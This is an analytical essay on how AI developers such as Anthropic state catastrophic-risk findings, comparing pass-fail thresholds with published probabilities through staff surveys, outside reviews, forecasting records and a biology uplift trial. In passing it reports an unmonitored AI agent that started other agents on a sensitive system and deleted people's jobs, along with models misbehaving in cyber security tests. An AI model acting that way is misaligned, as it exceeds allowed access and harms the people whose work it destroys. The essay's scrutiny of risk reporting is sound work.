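$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.98}{0.30 \times 0.98 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.32$$

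The test was valuable when weak models failed it. Now that they all pass, it tells the company almost nothing.

A 32 percent chance might be enough for Anthropic to add safeguards but far too low to persuade a government to restrict a whole industry. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". That line would have had to come early enough that companies reaching it were not yet imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to win support for worldwide action. He expects a long period between those two points.

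Anthropic still gives pass-fail verdicts when the evidence is unclear. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's finding that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the threshold depended heavily on how experts rated the model's advice. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, the rating exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

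This is a good argument against relying on a yes or no, but it supports publishing probabilities at least as well as prose, because "about 32 percent" is a clear way to say that a risk is neither low nor proven.

### Who decides whether the argument is strong?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he also argued that a company can always find an argument to convince itself if a release matters enough to it. Anthropic would judge the strength of its own arguments, and even readers who trusted it to do so might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with the same power. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep finding its own arguments strong after he no longer did.

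Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause is a credible sign that a company is worried because it sets the company back, while a report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway would cause much less alarm. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding any reports. They noted that Anthropic could easily have made some binding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

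Williams and Freund became more positive after considering what else Anthropic could have done. If it had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. If it had kept the promise but used its exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They preferred that a company openly drop a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also valued that the reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to them.

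Karnofsky responds to the charge of broken promises by saying that Anthropic always meant to revise the policy, and that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong thing. He accepts that Anthropic let people think the old promise was firmer than it was. His argument is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's point about who judges the new arguments. Until outsiders regularly review the reports, readers have to rely mostly on Anthropic's own judgement.

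Karnofsky also argues that staff can write more honestly if a bad finding doesn't automatically halt the company's work. Mowshowitz agreed that this was an advantage, and the second report, published in August, gave him some evidence. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed several embarrassing failures. In one, an employee's unmonitored AI agent started other agents on a system with very sensitive resources and accidentally deleted other people's jobs.

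Another failure involved the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and that about 50,000 people had access without them. A pass-fail capability test would have missed the problem, because the model's abilities were the same with the filters on or off. A risk report also covers safeguards, so Anthropic had to consider how the gap affected the risk.

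### How the ratings moved

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated each danger in words. The table compares those ratings with the August ratings, as Mowshowitz describes them. Misalignment means a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The February report used the narrower heading "sabotage".

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
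| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. Novel weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible overall |

In August, in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" in hindsight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that the February report's "very low" rating for automated research lacked adequate support. By August, Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

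Anthropic raised the misalignment rating, citing "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cyber security tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" to be cautious.

Greater uncertainty can raise an estimate of risk even if the arguments stay the same, as it did with Anna's forecast. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the company's safety arguments are sound and 1 in 50 if they are not. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the arguments should put the overall chance at about 0.03 percent. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 90 percent, the chance rises to about 0.21 percent, seven times as high. Anthropic was therefore right to let its doubts affect the rating, but readers can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means a small increase, a sevenfold one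 or a hundredfold one.

The rating had also stayed the same when the risk went up. Anthropic called the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low", but higher than for the models before it. For Mythos 5, a June copy of Anthropic's assessment gives the alignment risk as "low", while a July copy has "very low" in an otherwise identical sentence. The change may have been a correction. Without a published boundary between the two ratings, a reader can't check which one fits the evidence.

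Mowshowitz found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the August report and was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". He may think a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does, or he may use "medium" for a probability that Anthropic calls "low".

### What the words hide

American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the group, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

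Readers have the same trouble even when they know the official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent and "very unlikely" for those below 10 percent. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret such terms in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers varied widely and were generally closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when people had its definitions to consult. Putting the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped. Budescu and colleagues later found similar results in 24 countries.

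The words in a risk report probably hide more disagreement than the IPCC's do, because "low risk" combines a probability with a size of harm, while "very unlikely" describes only a probability. The two studies also tested words for ordinary probabilities. Interpretations could differ much more for rare catastrophes, where one person's "very low" might mean 1 in 100 and another's 1 in a million.

Anthropic's August analysis of misalignment also combines many such words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an explanation of that analysis, describes how Anthropic splits the risk into three parts: misalignment that takes one of eight listed routes to harm, misalignment that takes some other route, and misalignment that somebody causes on purpose. It then divides the first part into three kinds. For each kind $k$, it considers the probability that the misalignment exists ($p_k$),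 the harm it would do if nothing stopped it ($h_k$) and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent ($u_k$):

$$R_{\text{listed}} = \sum_{k} p_k\,h_k\,u_k$$

Anthropic fills in the formula with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
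| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, for probability and harm together | | Low |

Suppose Anna and Ben both accept every rating in the second row. Anna takes "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and "somewhat low" to mean 10 percent, so she puts the chance of harm that gets past the safeguards at 1 in 100,000. Ben takes them to mean 1 in 100 and 40 percent, which gives 1 in 250, or 400 times her estimate. The row has no harm rating, so they could differ by even more, and the worst outcomes are most likely to be in this row.

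Splitting the risk into parts makes some mistakes easier to find. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately caused misalignment as "low", so the total risk can't be lower than that. As Mowshowitz pointed out, this makes it hard to see how "very low" could still have been a reasonable rating for the total.

### Where Anthropic gives numbers

Anthropic doesn't say what probability or size of harm each rating stands for. GovAI's analysts knew of no other leading AI company that published structured explanations of this kind in early 2026. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 stated an acceptable risk in numbers.

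Anthropic does give some probabilities for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the August report puts the chance that a given group tries to develop one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20 percent. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's range for the total risk is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the total for ten such groups.

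If an event on the scale of COVID-19 costs 20 trillion dollars, that range puts the expected damage anywhere from 100 million to 40 billion dollars a year. Anthropic expects the worst engineered pathogens to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. These probabilities describe the danger itself, while the "low" rating describes the risk from Anthropic's models after safeguards, so the probabilities don't define "low".

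For automated research, Anthropic gives no probability and says "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Readers see only the rating its experts settled on and can't tell how much they disagree.

The numbers for biological weapons led to a more useful argument. Mowshowitz thought 5 to 20 percent was far too low a chance that a finished weapon would be used or released, given the history of accidents. He also asked how many groups Anthropic had counted, and whether the chance of success should depend on how much help the AI provides. Anthropic could answer each of these points with evidence. His suggestion that the misalignment risk is "medium" would be much harder to answer, because neither side has defined the word.

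A published key that matches risk terms to probabilities would help, but the IPCC's would be too coarse. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent, so a 1-in-200 chance of a pandemic would get the same label as a 1-in-a-million chance. A key for catastrophic AI risk would need categories for much smaller probabilities, and each would have to state the size of the harm. For example, "very low" could mean less than one chance in 100,000 a year of more than a million deaths.

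## Whether people who accept the same verdict hold different beliefs

Anna and Ben are invented. Real specialists who agree on a verdict might also agree on most of the beliefs behind it, in which case publishing their separate estimates would add little. Developers rarely publish what their staff believe about a threshold. The best direct evidence is a survey about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic ran before announcing in February 2026 that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

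### Sixteen people and one question

At the time, the threshold was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic had built automated research tasks to show when a model fell short of this, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for that. In one task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster using experimental supporting software. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic based its verdict mainly on what its staff thought.

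It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It asked them to assume improvements in tooling and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools and get through long tasks. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance.

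Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely. Three said it was likely with three months of improvements, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16. In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

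The staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them, and they could give any number. Their answers ran from 30 percent to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. That means the lowest estimate was 1.3 times as much work done with the model, and the highest was eight times as much. Different jobs probably explain some of the gap. Still, Anthropic's "none" included both the person with the lowest estimate and the person with the highest, and they may well have very different ideas about what the next model will be able to do.

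### Anything from 0 to 50 percent

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that this answer is compatible with any probability from 0 to 50 percent. All 16 people would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 1 percent or at 45 percent, but at 45 percent the company should have been preparing for the threshold to be crossed.

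Another problem is that Anthropic wanted to rule out crossing the threshold, which suggests a small probability, but asked only whether a crossing was more likely than not. METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. Percentages would be better, because the estimates of two people who both tick "unlikely" could still differ by a factor of 40.

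One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR wrote a second version of the review, expecting Anthropic to correct the wording.

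Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR considered this a minor problem and had no reason to think anyone had come under strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But a one-sided follow-up can bias the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose 4 of the 16 believe the model could do the job, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question. One believer then answers no and three doubters answer yes, which makes six yeses in total. If Anthropic talks only to those six, it corrects the three mistaken yeses but misses the mistaken no, and reports three believers instead of four.

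METR had other complaints about the wording. The survey's title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards answering no. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

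The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had said no, about a fifth of its technical staff could still have disagreed.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

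Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion for different reasons. One of METR's reasons was the model's record over months of public use, which did not exist when Anthropic released the model. They could easily disagree about a new model, because it would have no such record.

### What became of the survey

Anthropic surveyed its staff again in April, this time about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. It published their original answers without holding clarifying conversations, though it suspected that fewer people would have said yes after such conversations, as had happened with Opus 4.6.

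| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Said it might within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 ("a 50% chance") |
| Follow-up | With all five | None |
| Published summary | Nobody believed the model met the threshold | The answers above |
| Main basis for the verdict | The survey | The company's experience of using the model |

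About 30 percent of the staff gave one of the two higher answers each time (5 of 16, then 5 of 18), although Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend in capabilities. Both models may have been about equally far from replacing a researcher. Alternatively, people may expect more of an entry-level researcher as they get used to better models, or the samples may be too small to show a difference.

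Anthropic wrote that the April survey results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that they were also consistent with the model being one. The objection is fair, because a survey result is evidence for a no only if it is more likely when the answer really is no. But Anthropic did not rest its verdict on the survey. Its main stated reason was a judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. The company conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

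By September, Anthropic no longer included a staff survey in its evidence on automated research, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company relied instead on daily use of the model, a measure of how fast its models are improving, and a new test called CoBench, in which the model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

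CoBench is probably better evidence about the model than the opinions of 16 people. But the surveys were the only published sign of how much Anthropic's staff disagreed, and the company dropped them instead of adding the finer-grained answers METR had recommended.

### How far apart are experts in general?

Surveys of outside experts are much larger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, including weapons, false information and unemployment. The researchers ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers.

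For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming that practical safeguards were in place, the average stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

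The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and races between AI developers or states the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. But they put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for races. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be noise. If it is real, the two risks have the same average severity but different tails, a mild version of the Anna and Ben example.

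These figures can't show how far apart the experts were, because they are averages for the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities, which appears to describe how precisely they know the average. If 50 experts answered 1 percent and 50 answered 42 percent, the average would be 21.5 percent and the interval would run from about 17.5 to 25.5. No expert would have given a figure near 20 percent, but a reader might conclude that they broadly agreed on one.

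The width of the real interval suggests that the experts disagreed a lot. If 50 of them rated this risk, and the study calculated the interval in the usual way, their answers had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If more than 50 rated it, the standard deviation was larger. The data are public, so researchers can check the actual spread.

Experts who gave the same percentage may also have had very different events in mind. A loss of 100 billion dollars is only a fifth of one estimate of the world's annual losses from cybercrime, so it is much easier to reach than a million deaths. The top category has no upper limit, so it includes both a very expensive cyber attack and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the financial, human and political descriptions of each level might not be equivalent.

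The Forecasting Research Institute found a far wider gap when it asked specifically about the worst outcomes. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), it brought together 22 forecasters and experts already known to disagree. The more worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

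The gap was much smaller when the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with a median of 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the worried group. The groups therefore disagreed less about whether AI could eventually do great damage than about how soon it might and whether the damage would be existential.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to compare the premises of people's arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, did this with interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from the AI field. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic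 ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments on existential risk alone.

The opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they differed mainly in their forecasts and causal assumptions. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

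Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of a company that makes them, cited measured reductions in loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, didn't dispute those measurements but questioned whether a relationship with an artificial partner was the kind of good they were meant to capture.

The method has weaknesses. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so the language models had to infer it. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise. Two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. Koçak and colleagues also stress that what people argue in public may differ from the reasoning that convinced them.

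The study may also understate how much values affect a verdict. Podcast guests can easily agree that extinction would be terrible, but members of a safety committee have to decide how large a chance of disaster justifies delaying a product. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about that.

### Why outsiders cannot stand in for insiders

Neither study can show what people inside AI companies believe about a particular verdict. The Delphi panel answered questions about broad kinds of risk, not about whether a specific model had crossed a threshold. Some podcast guests, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, run AI companies, but they were speaking to the public and had a company's reputation to protect.

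Insiders also have evidence that outside experts don't. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, with no plan to release it. In the public version of its August risk report, the company also removed many of its measures of how quickly AI is speeding up its research. Employees who can see these things might agree with one another more than outside experts do, because they share more information. Or they might disagree more, because they are arguing about a capability that could be months away.

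Reviewers can see more of the evidence than the public can. METR saw the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and an internal review of the risk report. But it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and removed nothing from METR's review. METR hopes that in future the company will only be able to redact sensitive information.

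Public information shows that insiders have disagreed. Five of the 16 staff first gave answers that conflicted with the verdict on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same month that it had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause a catastrophe. Some of the apparent disagreement about Opus 4.6 was confusion over the question. Nobody outside the company can tell how much disagreement remained afterwards, because the form had no way to record it.

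### Sixteen climate scientists

Climate researchers have faced a similar problem. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), using expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from experts. They asked each scientist for a full probability distribution of how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Many elicitation studies combine the experts' answers, but Morgan and Keith published all 16 distributions side by side.

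Most of the scientists' distributions for warming overlapped a great deal, but one scientist expected far less warming and was very sure of it. The scientists disagreed more about other features of the climate than official consensus reports suggested. A single agreed range would therefore have summarized most opinions about warming reasonably well, but opinions about some other features poorly. Readers could see this difference only because Morgan and Keith had published each scientist's answers.

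Anthropic also surveyed 16 people. If it had published an anonymous percentage from each, readers could have seen whether the staff clustered near 1 percent, were spread out up to 50 percent, or mostly agreed except for one or two who were very worried.

Consensus reports can also leave out the worst outcomes. In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The IPCC said so and warned that larger rises were possible, but gave no probability for them. In response, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year in *The Limits of Consensus* that the drive for agreement had focused attention on the expected outcome. They said governments now needed a fuller account of the uncertainty, including the possible collapse of ice sheets.

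The scientists who approved the 2007 range did not have to agree about the ice sheets, because the range did not cover them. Capability thresholds can have the same effect, since staff can agree that a model can't replace a researcher without agreeing about what would happen if it could.

The IPCC later published both. In 2021 it gave a likely range of sea-level rise for each level of emissions, and added that a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It still didn't attach a precise probability to that rise, but a city planning a flood barrier now had a figure for the bad case.

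### Three separate disagreements

A dispute about the risk from an AI model can be about what the model can do now, how fast the next ones will improve, or how much harm a model with the dangerous capability would cause. Let $c$ be the probability that the current model has the capability, $g$ the probability that a new model gains it within a year if this one lacks it, and $h$ the probability of a catastrophe once some model has it. Then

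$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \left[c + (1-c)\,g\right] h$$

The table shows five imaginary employees. All of them think it is less than 50 percent likely that the current model has the capability, so all would answer "unlikely".

| Employee | Has it now ($c$) | Gains it within a year ($g$) | Catastrophe if so ($h$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least worried | 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Less sure about the current model | 45% | 20% | 2% | 1.1% |
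| Expects faster progress | 5% | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Expects harm to be likelier | 5% | 20% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Differs on all three | 45% | 80% | 20% | 18% |

The last employee thinks a catastrophe is about 37 times as likely as the first does. In this example, doubts about the current model account for the smallest part of the gap, although a verdict covers only the current model.

Real disagreements may divide differently between the present and the future, and the balance probably shifts as models improve. When a capability is still far away, people can agree about the present and disagree about the future, as LeCun and Yampolskiy do. Near a threshold, they also start to disagree about what models can already do. For example, two of the Anthropic staff initially said that Opus 4.6 could already do a job that 11 of their colleagues thought it was unlikely to be capable of even within three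 months.

People can look at the same graph and disagree about whether progress is accelerating. Anthropic's measure of its models' capabilities jumped above its earlier trend with Mythos Preview. By September the company had concluded that this was probably a one-time jump, after which progress continued at about the old pace. But its August risk report had mentioned early signs of possible acceleration. One employee could accept that the jump was a one-time event, another could suspect that the signs of acceleration mattered more, and both could sign the verdict that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

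METR and Anthropic disagreed on the third question when they discussed Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could be dangerous before that point, because progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction.

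Each of these disagreements needs different evidence. Better tests, such as CoBench, can narrow the first. For the second, staff could record their forecasts before each new model and compare them with what happened. The third depends on assumptions about attackers, defences and how institutions would respond, and a model's test scores provide little evidence about those. A survey could collect $c$, $g$ and $h$ as separate percentages, and it would take each person only a few minutes longer than the form Anthropic used. METR's "<1%" option would have improved the answers about $c$, but respondents still would not have given estimates of $g$ or $h$.

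## Whether the probabilities can be estimated well enough to use

A company could ask its staff for these three percentages now. People who want probabilities published think even rough answers would be worth having, but their critics think the numbers would look far more exact than the knowledge behind them.

### The charge of false precision

The critics can point to the state of the research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of work on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely, described existing studies as nascent, "often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still saw a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", which they attributed to rapid technological change.

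Errors also grow when analysts multiply uncertain quantities. Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities, each typically wrong by a factor of three. If all five errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 243. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. A board that reads only "0.4 percent a year" can't tell how uncertain the number is, and may trust it as much as the failure rate of a jet engine.

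Defenders of published estimates reply that a pass-fail verdict rests on the same weak evidence, and that keeping the number private doesn't improve the judgement behind it. To account for a twelvefold error, they would publish the range, here about 0.03 to 5 percent, so that nobody mistakes the estimate for a measurement.

Both arguments depend on how well people can forecast these things. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked some forecasts against what happened.

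### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions now have answers. Four of these concerned AI progress, and on those four, experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance.

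The same kind of mistake appears in later surveys. The first two rows of the table come from the institute's regular panel of AI experts, as reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last row comes from a study of biological risk by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

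| Question | When asked | Typical expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of hard programming problems | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
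| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | Before April 2025 | After 2030 | By April 2025 |

The programming result probably makes the experts' forecasts look worse than they were. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a model could score 33 percent by solving five. Forecasters did better in a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the survey and found that the median forecasts were mostly close, although the one for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was about 20 percentage points too low.

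Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. A developer estimating how likely its next model is to cross a threshold should therefore start by extending the trend in its models' test scores, then ask its staff for reasons to expect something different.

Mistakes about speed also affect estimates of the worst outcomes. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures are 2 and 10 percent. Someone who is wrong about the speed of progress will therefore be wrong about this risk by a factor of 5 to 12, even if they judge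 everything else perfectly.

### Forecasts of a biological disaster

Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3 percent. When asked to assume that AI matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, the median expert said 1.5 percent.

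According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5 percent. But when the institute surveyed another group some months later, using a similar definition of a disaster, the median was again 0.3 percent. The new group may have been more optimistic, or may have thought the test mattered less. Either way, a developer can't assume it can infer the risk from the test score.

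The same experts gave useful answers about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their models hard to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody can check either estimate, but the experts evidently thought these two measures would remove most of the added risk.

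### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing people who are given an AI model with people who aren't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. The non-profit Active Site organised the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory, with harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

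| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, people with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

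AI did seem to help people make progress. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

AI helps novices much more with answering questions on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so the researchers could be confident that AI helped. A company that relied only on this kind of test would probably have overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory.

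This is very likely the unnamed trial that Anthropic called ambiguous when it rewrote its policy, since Hong and colleagues thank Anthropic staff for their help. New models came out during the trial, and participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. The paper appeared in February, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6.

One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that a team of four had worked on it for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author suggests running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial cost 1.9 million dollars, less than one well-known set of biology questions did.

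This schedule could work for a model that a company can later withdraw or protect better, but it would be too late for a model that anyone can download.

### Safe and dangerous in the same interval

The trial's designers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

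If the success rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the interval puts the rate with AI between about 1.6 and 17 percent. AI could therefore seriously hinder an amateur, or it could enable about one more person in ten to complete the work. A company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" in either case.

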